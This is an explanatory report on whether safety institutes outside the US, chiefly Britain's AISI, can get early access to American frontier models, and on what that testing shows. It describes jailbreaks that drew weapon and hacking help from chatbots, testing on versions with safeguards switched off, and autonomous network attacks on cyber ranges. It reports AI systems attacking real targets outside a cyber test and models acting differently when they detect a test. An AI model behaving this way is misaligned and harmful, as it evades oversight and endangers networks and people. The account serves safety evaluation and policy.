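# Access to American frontier AI models for safety institutes outside the United States

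## Who tests AI models before release, and why most testers depend on American companies

Since 2023, several governments have set up institutes that test advanced AI models for dangers to the public. Some of these institutes have early access, meaning a company lets them examine a model before its general release. Most of the models belong to American companies, which share them voluntarily.

In 2026 the US government interrupted the sharing twice. In June it imposed export controls (legal restrictions on supplying a technology abroad or to foreign nationals) on two models made by the American company Anthropic. In September the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from Britain's institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access came back after 17 days (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). The June decision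 alone set off a "major panic" among people outside the United States who think about AI for a living, according to Manthorpe in *Andy Burnham’s AI Question*.

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. One such model can hold a conversation, write software, look for weaknesses in a computer network and explain a laboratory procedure. Recent ones can work on a task for hours without human intervention. Britain's AI minister, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament in September that the length of the cyber tasks these models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that most of the newest models had exceeded that trend. At that pace, a tester with access only to last winter's models knows rather little about a new release.

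### The testers

A government tester tries to find out what harm a model could help someone do, and how much work it takes to get past the safeguards added by the developer (the company that trained the model). The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of the British institute's experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused when they asked directly, but they then ran an algorithm that sent it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and equipment with a step-by-step recipe. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. Other staff study whether models can attack computer networks, shift people's political opinions, or recognise a test and behave differently during it.

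They work for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced in November 2023 at a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. When its chair, Ian Hogarth, arrived in Whitehall in June 2023, the responsible ministry had one AI researcher, he recalled in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). A year later the institute had more than 30. By October 2026 it had "over a hundred exceptional technical experts", the minister said in a speech at Imperial College London (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*).

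AISI was called the AI *Safety* Institute until February 2025. Kyle (2025), then science secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In July 2026 a minister said that the institute would become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly.

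The New York Times put the government's backing for AISI at £360 million, about $480 million, and in October 2026 ministers announced another £120 million in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). But AISI lacks power. It regulates nothing, and developers do not tell it how they train their best models. In a House of Lords debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister said the institute has early access because developers respect it. That may well be true, but the government cannot force developers to respect the institute.

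The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, which is part of the Department of Commerce. It tests models and is the government's main contact for developers who want testing. It has far less money than AISI, about $10 million this year according to the New York Times, although the British figure covers more than one year.

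The European Union divides the work between the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and ENISA, the Union's cybersecurity agency. The AI Office enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Act also gives the Commission the legal power to evaluate models, a power AISI does not have. ENISA began as an adviser on network security, and it is relevant here because the strongest models can now find and exploit flaws in software.

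Japan set up its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 and attached it to a government agency for information technology. South Korea opened its own that November inside a state research institute for electronics and telecommunications. Singapore made a research centre at Nanyang Technological University its safety institute. Australia, Canada, China, France and India have similar bodies.

Many of these institutes belong to an international network that governments agreed to create in Seoul in May 2024 and that first met in San Francisco six months later. AISI had argued that such a network would spread the work of testing and make it simpler for developers to deal with many countries at once. The network has no models of its own, so each member still depends on what developers choose to share with it.

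### The developers

| Developer | Best-known models | Head office | Home jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT | San Francisco | United States |
| Anthropic | Claude | San Francisco | United States |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini | London (owner in California) | United Kingdom and United States |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi | Beijing | China |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | Hangzhou | China |
| Z.ai | GLM | Beijing | China |
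| Alibaba | Qwen | Hangzhou | China |
| Mistral AI | Mistral | Paris | France |

Meta, Amazon and xAI also train large models, and all three are American.

Google DeepMind is hard to classify as British or American. It was founded in London as an independent company, and Google bought it in 2014. Its headquarters are still in London, so British law applies to its offices and staff. But its parent company, Alphabet, is American and has to obey American orders. US export rules also apply to American technology abroad, so being in London does not by itself exempt a model.

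Chinese developers answer to the Chinese government. They also usually publish the weights of their best models, which are the numbers learned in training that make a model work, so anyone, including a foreign government, can download and run those models. The leading American models are closed, so outsiders, including testers, can use them only through a service that the developer controls.

### The argument

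Put together, these facts suggest that Washington holds a switch. As an argument the worry has five premises:

1. The most capable models are made by companies subject to US law.
2. Foreign institutes have no enforceable right to test those models before release.
3. The US government can stop or delay sharing, by order or by request.
4. Developers will comply.
5. Nothing else the institutes can do yields the same knowledge.

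Therefore a US administration can deprive foreign institutes of the ability to assess models before release.

The conclusion is about what an administration can do, so someone could accept the whole argument and still think that no administration would want to do it, or would want to for long. Compliance needs its own premise because a request, unlike an order, works only if the company goes along with it. The last premise is easy to overlook, but without it the argument would show little harm, because an institute that could learn as much from the public version a day after launch would lose only a day.

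The rest of the argument depends on the first premise, that the best models come from American companies. If they came from Chinese or French companies, an American order could not block anyone's access to them.

### Are the most capable models under US law?

On the evidence up to December 2026 they are, with a lead over everyone else of a few months.

The longest record comes from Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmark results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By that score, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

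Epoch's data list Google DeepMind, which has its head office in London, under both the United States and the United Kingdom. Its Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scores 154 there, against 152 for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released a month later. The error ranges overlap, so the two-point difference means little, but Gemini 3 Pro has a fair claim to the top of the table. The premise that the leading models come "from the United States" still holds, because it concerns whose law binds the developer, and American law binds Google DeepMind through its owner. The looser version that people often give, that all the best AI is made in America, does not hold.

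More recent figures show a smaller gap, though they compare the United States with China only indirectly, by comparing closed models with open-weight ones. The two comparisons are nearly the same at the moment because the best open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have lagged by four months on average since January 2026. The AI researcher Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index to measure how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score. On 3 December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, a score that an earlier Claude had reached 93 days before. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

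But some evidence suggests that the best Chinese models are close to the American ones. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index for 2026 put the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%, which it described as near parity. In October the programmer Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the testing company Artificial Analysis had scored the new Kimi at 55, above Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, all at 53, and below only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. The company's own page, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, ranked it lower, at fourth, which is still remarkable for a model that anyone would soon be able to download.

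Neither finding weakens the premise much. A percentage gap in scores is a poor guide to a gap in time. On Raschka's numbers, a score difference of about 8% amounts to three months. Even at its peak in the October ranking, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was not first. By early December it trailed the top closed models on the same index by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Part of that drop may come from changes to the index, whose component tests vary between versions, but Anthropic had also released Claude Fable 5.2 in the meantime.

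General scores could also mislead because institutes worry about particular dangers, and a model that is third overall might be the best in the world at one of them. For hacking, however, direct evidence favours the closed models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, tested two open-weight Chinese models on 70 short cyber tasks and several simulated networks and found them four to seven months behind the closed frontier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months.

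In July 2026 AISI and CAISI together tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, within a week of its launch. One test was a simulated attack on a corporate network, which takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models step 28.5. A second test asked the models to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. The best American models achieved the most serious kind of attack, full control over what the target runs, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did not achieve it on any.

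These results were preliminary and covered only a few benchmarks. Kimi K3 also took over the whole network in one of ten attempts, so the gap between it and the American models is not enormous. The comparison depended on American cooperation, because the institutes ran versions of the American models with safeguards switched off, which the public does not get.

No comparable public measurement establishes whether American or Chinese models are more capable in biological and chemical weapons, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results. The general scores make a Chinese lead in either field seem unlikely, but the evidence that American models lead is weaker there than in cyber.

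A lead of three or four months matters a great deal to an institute that wants to see a new danger before the public does, because an ability that no model had before will appear first in an American one. The lead hardly matters to someone choosing a chatbot. AISI treats the interval as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to repair their systems before anyone can download the same ability without safeguards. An institute without that access would spend those months waiting for an open model to catch up.

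The true lead may also be longer than these charts show, because they cover only models that the public can use. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Chinese developers may also keep models back, but the best-documented case is American. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos but did not make it public, for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. Instead, it supplied the model only to selected organisations, which is known as restricted release. The New York Times reported that AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing. AISI published its findings six days after the announcement.

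## What early access lets a tester do

Early access combines two permissions. One sets how much of a model and its defences a tester may see and alter, and the other sets how long before everyone else the tester may start. Companies often grant both together, but a company could give an institute the ordinary chatbot a month before launch, or a version without safeguards a month after it. Losing the head start would affect an institute very differently from losing the version without safeguards.

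### How deep the access goes

Much of the public evidence about AISI's access comes from two accounts published on the same day in September 2025: OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. AISI broadly confirmed them in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, saying that both companies had given it non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

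| What the tester gets | Question it can answer | Has AISI had it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | What can a member of the public get out of the model? | Yes |
| Versions with reduced safeguards | What could the model do if its safeguards failed? | Yes, from both companies |
| Visible reasoning | Why did the model, or the system watching it, decide as it did? | Yes, for OpenAI's monitoring models |
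| Permission to retrain | What could the model do after someone trained it further? | Neither company mentions it |
| Internal documents | What are the safeguards supposed to stop, and how? | Yes, from both companies |
| The weights | What can a tester find out without the developer's service or consent? | Only where anyone can download them |

The AI Security Institute's first published results, from April 2024, covered models that anyone could use. It found that even basic jailbreaks, or ways of getting past a model's safeguards, worked on them. But when a model refuses a request, the tester doesn't learn whether it could have done the task. This problem grows as safeguards improve. OpenAI reports that in its own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

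Testers can avoid this problem by using versions with reduced safeguards. They can also use these versions to learn which safeguard stops a harmful answer, since a modern chatbot usually has at least two. Developers train the model itself to refuse dangerous requests, and they add classifiers, separate programs that read the conversation and block dangerous material.

For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the private tester SecureBio received several versions of one OpenAI model with different safeguards and checked whether each would help someone evade the screening of DNA orders. With full safeguards, the model refused every time. With the classifiers off, it refused only 2.1% of the time. A version with no safeguards never refused, and scored 69.8% on the task. A tester with only the public version would have seen it refuse every time, without learning that the model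 itself contributed almost nothing to those refusals.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called the chain of thought, can help testers tell whether a model is behaving well only because it has detected that it is being tested. OpenAI gave AISI the chain of thought of the models it uses to monitor for biological misuse, so the testers could see why a monitor had let something through. OpenAI's account does not mention the chatbots' own reasoning.

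Some abilities stay hidden however a tester words the request, but a little further training can bring them out. Retraining can also remove a model's tendency to refuse, which is probably the first thing a thief with the weights would try. A developer can let testers retrain the model on its own computers, so they don't need a copy of the weights.

Documents from the developer save testers a lot of time. Anthropic supplied descriptions of its safeguards, lists of known weaknesses and its detailed content rules, including specific prohibited requests. Without the rules, a tester who gets an alarming answer cannot be sure whether the safeguard failed or the developer meant to allow it. Documents are not really a higher level of access than retraining, since AISI had them without any sign that it could also retrain the model.

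A tester that has a model's weights can run the model on its own computers for as long as it likes. AISI can do this with Chinese models that anyone can download, such as GLM-5.2. None of the access that OpenAI and Anthropic describe giving AISI includes the weights, so either company, or a government able to direct it, can end AISI's access at any moment.

### When the access comes

A developer's own staff use a new model first. Sometimes selected outsiders get it next, and then it goes on general release.

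While a model is still in internal use, a tester's findings can change almost anything, including whether the company keeps using it. OpenAI treats internal use as a distinct stage and gives it a separate section in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). OpenAI says that before its staff could use GPT-6 Astra, the model had to pass the company's own evaluation of alignment (roughly, whether a model does what its developers intend). Anthropic says that it gave AISI and CAISI access "at various stages of model development", which may or may not include the period before its own staff began using a model.

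The internal stage matters because a model can do damage before anyone releases it. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI described recent incidents in which AI systems, instructed only to complete a cyber test, attacked real targets outside it. AISI therefore tested GPT-6 Astra for the same behaviour before its public release, with the model's cyber classifiers off and every action simulated. The model made such attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. A test that begins a week before launch would come too late to prevent such an accident inside the company.

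During a restricted release, the developer can still add safeguards, drop a customer or cancel the general launch. This stage can be very short. OpenAI supplied GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations first and promised it to paying users "over the coming days".

A tester can still influence a model after general release, at least if the model is closed, because the developer can keep changing the service. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and kept testing it after release. During this work it found two new security flaws, which OpenAI fixed within one business day of being told. But a fix cannot undo what users have already done with a dangerous ability, and a developer cannot recall copies of a model whose weights are public.

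The length of access also matters, because useful testing goes in rounds. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and sent OpenAI preliminary findings on 30 October. It received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. The model went on general release on 17 November. SecureBio found the weak refusals in the preliminary round. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request on the same task even with the classifiers off, and SecureBio had time to check it. If its access had lasted five days instead of 18, SecureBio could have reported the weakness but probably not confirmed the fix.

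### Was the Mythos test "pre-deployment"?

Companies and governments often call this work "pre-deployment testing", but the term can be ambiguous. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, and AISI published its findings days after the announcement. By then the model was already reaching those organisations, but the public still could not use it, so whether the testing was "pre-deployment" depends on which group is meant.

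If Anthropic learned the results of AISI's testing only after it announced Mythos, they could not have influenced its decision to keep the model from the public. They could still influence its next decision, about who else should get the model and which safeguards a wider release would need. AISI could also use its findings to warn the British government and the people who defend its networks, which is valuable whether or not Anthropic changed anything.

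The model also changed during this period. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. The newer version completed AISI's 32-step network attack in six of ten attempts, up from three of ten for the first version. With only ten attempts each, two equally able versions could easily differ by that much through luck. But the newer version was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on industrial equipment, succeeding in three of ten attempts. An institute that tested Mythos only once, in April, would have had results for an outdated version before the model was available to the public.

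Knowing which version the institute tested and who was already using it is more informative than knowing that the test took place "before deployment". If a memorandum promised access "before deployment" without defining the term, a developer could supply the model to dozens of companies before giving the institute access.

### AISI's hardest network

Zero Energy is the clearest recent example of what depth and timing each contribute. It is a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which a model has to plan and carry out an attack by itself. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, AISI called Zero Energy its hardest range to date.

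The network belongs to an imaginary company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. AISI had planted a weak route in each of its earlier ranges for models to find. It planted none in this one because it wanted to know whether a model could discover its own way into a network that experts had tried to secure, as it explained in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The model started with a connection to the network but no login details. AISI told it to gain administrative control of the research systems and gave it no help after that.

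| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. Many headlines reported GPT-6.2 Astra's best run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, but the median time and cost are a better guide to what the model usually needs. It succeeded in all twelve of its runs, which by the usual 95% standard is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%.

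*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) sets out AISI's many caveats. The network had automated protection but no security staff, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond. One standard Windows protection was off because it worked poorly in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The network was small, with no real users and no cloud services. A configuration error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, as though an attacker already had a foothold. The next version of the range will have separate tests for getting into the network and moving around inside it.

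All this makes it hard to say how the models would do against a real company with competent defenders. Other limits of the test may have led it to understate what the models can do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". A larger budget or a human helper might have improved it, and even GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time. The comparison between the models is more reliable than any prediction about real networks, since both Astra models succeeded in every completed run on a network where the older model always failed.

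GPT-6.2 Astra is the only one of the three models that AISI clearly tested before release. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the runs took place from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI launched the model on 17 November. AISI began its harder ranges only after April and spent five months on Zero Energy, so that range cannot have been ready before September. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July, so its runs came after release. GPT-6 Astra was public by 28 September, which left a few weeks at most for any advance testing on the range.

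Four days is not long for this kind of work. Twelve median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would take more than a week one after another, so AISI must have run several at once. At GPT-6 Astra's slower median pace, four days allow only two consecutive runs, with an adjustment between them. That leaves little time to find a configuration error, repair the network and start again. A test that takes five months to build also has to be started before the model arrives, so an institute has to guess months ahead what the next model will be able to do. AISI, for example, expected Zero Energy to last much longer than it did.

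No customer could use GPT-6.2 Astra before 17 November, and after that date the cyber safeguards would have hindered an ordinary customer trying to obtain the same results. AISI ran all three models with those safeguards off, and it says the results do not reflect public use. OpenAI offers a more permissive version, with monitoring, to approved security professionals, who might get closer to AISI's results. The runs are affordable, at about $2,000 for a dozen at the median price.

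For this measurement, the depth of AISI's access mattered more than the timing. If OpenAI had supplied the same unprotected version on 18 November, AISI would have got the same figures about a week later, but it might never have got them from the public version alone. The earlier date gave OpenAI a chance to act on the results before launch.

It is hard to establish whether AISI's results affected how OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI told The Guardian it had launched the model with tighter safeguards on riskier cyber requests than AISI's test version had, and with extra vetting for anyone who wanted broader access. This suggests that AISI's results may have had some effect, but OpenAI was already worried. In August it had said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached "Critical", the top level on its own scale of cyber danger. A model reaches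 that level if, for example, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. AISI's results support the "Critical" rating that OpenAI gave the model at launch, but the company might well have chosen the same rating and safeguards without them.

### What the developers fixed

The September 2025 accounts are better evidence that testing changes products, because both companies describe particular repairs.

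OpenAI's work with AISI on biological misuse began in May 2025 and continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. AISI attacked prototype safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked again. The two teams met about weekly. OpenAI switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts so AISI could keep testing, and built special configurations for the testers as results came in.

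AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. In response, OpenAI repaired parts of the product, corrected how it enforced its policies and retrained some classifiers. It also strengthened its monitoring against a set of universal jailbreaks, which are methods that work across many harmful requests, and closed configuration gaps that had let harmful material through unmoderated. By the end, according to OpenAI, AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger. Finding a universal jailbreak now took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that a real attacker would probably have lost their account before succeeding.

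Anthropic gave AISI and CAISI several early versions of its classifiers, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and let them see the classifiers' scores. The teams were in contact daily at critical times. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses the testers found and improved its detection of disguised requests. One universal jailbreak led it to restructure the safeguards altogether, because a patch would have stopped that attack but left similar ones open. The testers found weaknesses before and after the models' release.

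Both companies were describing their own cooperation with governments and had an incentive to make it look productive. Neither gives a success rate for attacks before and after the repairs or mentions a launch that the findings delayed. OpenAI also concedes that the inside information helped AISI find some failures that real attackers would have had much more trouble finding. Still, the companies describe specific repairs, and AISI endorsed the accounts on the day they were published.

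It is less clear how much of this depended on AISI, the British institute. Anthropic credits AISI and CAISI together, and NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, attributes the improvements to CAISI's research in partnership with AISI. If CAISI could have found the same weaknesses alone, an American developer would lose little by dropping AISI. The best evidence that it would lose something comes from OpenAI's biological safeguards, where OpenAI credits those dozen or more reports to AISI alone.

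## What the voluntary agreements promise and what they leave open

No law obliged OpenAI or Anthropic to give AISI this access, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the institute relies on the companies' goodwill. But a company can bind itself by contract, or make a public promise so specific that breaking it would be embarrassing. Whether AISI has either kind of protection depends on what companies and governments agreed to, and most of the published documents are short.

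### Bletchley Park and Seoul

British politicians have tended to trace AISI's access to the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023. In April 2024 Greg Clark, then chair of the House of Commons science committee, asked the government to confirm that AISI had seen developers' forthcoming models "as was agreed at Bletchley Park" (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions Debate*, 2024). The summit's published outcome contains no such agreement.

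The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is a statement that Britain issued as chair after a meeting of ten countries, the European Union and ten companies. The governments recognise an increasing role in making sure that outsiders evaluate frontier models "developed within their countries", before and after deployment. They would work with other governments "as appropriate" and planned to share results with countries where the model would be used. The companies accept a responsibility to test their models, but none commits to giving a model to AISI.

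The wording of the Bletchley statement puts the US government first in line to test a model made in California. The statement also preserves other governments' responsibility to protect their citizens from models deployed in their countries. Britain could cite that responsibility to explain why it wants to test an American model, but the statement obliges nobody to supply one. An American official could quote the statement to defend US-first review, in which American agencies test a model before any foreign government receives it, at least as easily as a British official could quote it to object.

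The companies may have promised more in private. Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* reports that Clark's committee wrote in May 2024 of a "reported agreement" at Bletchley. That wording suggests the committee had not seen one either. In a press release from the summit, the UK government claimed only that governments now had a role in seeing that external testing took place.

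Six months later, on 21 May 2024, 16 companies made their own voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul. The text appears in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. They promised to assess a frontier model's risks before deploying it, and not to deploy it if they could not keep those risks below limits set in advance.

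The commitments on outside testing are much weaker. Risk assessments "should consider" the results of external evaluations "as appropriate". These evaluations could come from, for example, independent evaluators, the company's "home government" (the government of the country where it has its headquarters) or other bodies that government deems appropriate. AISI could qualify as an independent evaluator or as a body the US government deems appropriate, but neither status would entitle it to access to a model.

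Companies also promised to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders take part in assessing their models. A company that announced no government had tested its new model would still have kept this promise.

### Britain's memoranda with four developers

Since 2025 Britain has made more specific arrangements with individual developers, usually through memorandums, which are written agreements that state intentions and are normally not legally binding. The science ministry signed the first three, while Microsoft's agreement is with AISI itself.

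| Developer | Date | Access to models | When | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February 2025 | None promised | – | No term stated |
| OpenAI | July 2025 | None promised | – | No term stated |
| Google DeepMind | December 2025 | "Priority technical access" | Not stated | 36 months |
| Microsoft | May 2026 | Text unpublished | Text unpublished | Text unpublished |

Most of the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) concerns public services, science and the economy. In the one paragraph on AISI, the ministry and Anthropic agree to "continue their research collaboration" on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. The paragraph does not describe the existing arrangement.

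OpenAI committed to even less. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), the collaboration "may include" expanding OpenAI's partnership with AISI, for instance through a new programme for sharing technical information. OpenAI described the terms as "non-binding commitments to explore".

When they signed the memoranda, both companies were giving AISI far more access than the memoranda promised. OpenAI signed in July 2025, while AISI was working on OpenAI's biological safeguards. The access never depended on the memoranda, so their vagueness is no reason to expect it to stop, but if it does stop, Britain cannot claim that the companies broke a promise.

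Google DeepMind's promise is the firmest of those published. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), the company promises to give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models". The memorandum does not specify over whom AISI has priority, or at what stage. If AISI got a model on launch day, with better tools than ordinary customers, Google DeepMind could reasonably say it had kept its promise.

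In *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, a post on the company's website, Isaac and Larter (2025) present the memorandum as expanding the company's work with AISI from testing, which began in 2023, to wider joint research. They list access to proprietary models among its benefits, as a way "to accelerate research progress". This purpose differs from checking a model before launch, and much of that research could use a model that is already public.

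The memorandum runs for 36 months from the last signature, until about the end of 2028. The British government signed it with Google LLC of Mountain View, California, so even the developer with its head office in London made its promise to Britain through an American company.

Microsoft's agreement is the hardest to assess, because neither side has published it. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes joint work with AISI on how to evaluate dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and on how chatbots affect people in sensitive situations. AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* describes the same work in a few sentences. Microsoft mentions testing its frontier models, but neither announcement mentions testing them before release or says whether the agreement is binding.

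The three published memoranda are expressly voluntary and not legally binding. None has an exit procedure, though a company has little need for one when the agreement does not bind it. None provides for an objection by another government. If Washington asked a developer to withhold a model, these documents would not require the developer to warn Britain, consult it or resist the request.

All three contain a clause preserving any binding agreements made elsewhere, so AISI may have contracts that the public has not seen. It probably does, since a company would want some assurance of secrecy before handing over a model without safeguards. But a secrecy agreement restricts what AISI may do with a model it has already received, and does not oblige the developer to supply the next one. A minister has also attributed AISI's early access to developers' respect for it, which would be an odd explanation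 if AISI had an enforceable right to new models. On the published evidence, then, the second premise is true of Britain.

### CAISI's agreements

CAISI has more in writing than AISI, though its agreements are also voluntary as far as outsiders can tell. It made its first two in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic, and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reports. A spokesperson told Axios in May 2026 that both partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*).

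On 5 May 2026 CAISI added voluntary agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* links the announcement to alarm in Washington about Anthropic's Mythos model.

The US government has announced all five agreements without publishing their texts, so it is impossible to say what changed in the renegotiation, or whether any clause restricts what a developer may show to a foreign institute. But the official description, in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, is much more specific than anything Britain has published. The agreements allow the government to evaluate models before public release, and to do so in classified settings. Evaluators from other parts of the government can take part. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on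 models that were still unreleased, and developers had often supplied versions with reduced safeguards.

Microsoft announced its British and American agreements together, but NIST describes the American one as providing for evaluations before deployment, while AISI describes the British one as research into methods. The difference may be partly a matter of presentation, since Microsoft's own post describes both mainly as research. Still, in the autumn of 2026 Microsoft had an understanding with the American government about early testing of new models. If it had a similar one with the British government, neither side had made it public.

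### The partnership between the two institutes

AISI could in principle avoid this problem by getting access to new models through CAISI. The British and American institutes have had a memorandum with each other since 1 April 2024, and the AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* lists "share model access" among the partnership's purposes.

The UK government's official summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), says the UK and US institutes intended to develop a common approach to evaluations, do research together, explore exchanging staff and carry out at least one joint test on a "publicly accessible model". They also intended to share information in accordance with national laws and contracts. The science secretary gave Parliament the same list two weeks later (UK Parliament, *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research*, 2024). Neither version includes sharing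 an unreleased model.

The British government published only a summary of the memorandum, so the full text may contain a clause on model access. "Share model access" may also just mean that a developer would open a model to both institutes at once, as Anthropic later did with its safeguards. In either case, the condition about laws and contracts limits what AISI could get this way. CAISI cannot pass on a model that a developer has given it in confidence, and an American legal restriction would take precedence over the memorandum.

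The partnership still seems to be active. In September 2025 the AI Security Institute credited it with helping the two institutes test Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards. In July 2026 they jointly examined Kimi K3, the kind of test on a public model anticipated in the 2024 summary.

The two governments tried to broaden their relationship on 18 September 2025, when they signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, which covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing. The White House announced that the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership between the institutes (*President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom*, 2025). The deal's text, published by the White House as *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, commits the institutes to work towards best practice in measurement and standards, a better understanding of the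 most advanced models, and staff exchanges. It contains no commitment to share models.

The deal is not legally binding, and either government can leave it by giving notice, which takes effect after 180 days if they cannot agree on a date. The deal also takes effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a separate trade agreement. On 15 December 2025 officials confirmed that the United States had suspended the deal, and the British side said Washington had been pressing for trade concessions outside technology, according to the Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025). A day later Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, said Britain had to make "substantial progress" in the trade talks before the deal could resume (Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025)).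 It is unclear whether the deal has resumed.

Google DeepMind had promised to support the deal in a memorandum that the British government published four days before officials confirmed the suspension. The suspension seems to have done AISI little damage. The two governments had agreed that the deal would not change their existing agreements, so the 2024 memorandum survived, and the Kimi test took place seven months later. But the US government had shown that it would suspend technical cooperation with Britain over an unrelated dispute.

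### Why developers agree

Developers have practical reasons to give AISI access to their models. Microsoft argues that testing for national security risks requires expertise that only bodies like CAISI and AISI, along with their partner agencies, have. A company cannot easily hire people who know how intelligence agencies think about weapons, and some of AISI's staff come from those agencies. The New York Times reports that the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Google DeepMind, at least, gets this help without paying for it, since its memorandum creates no financial commitments.

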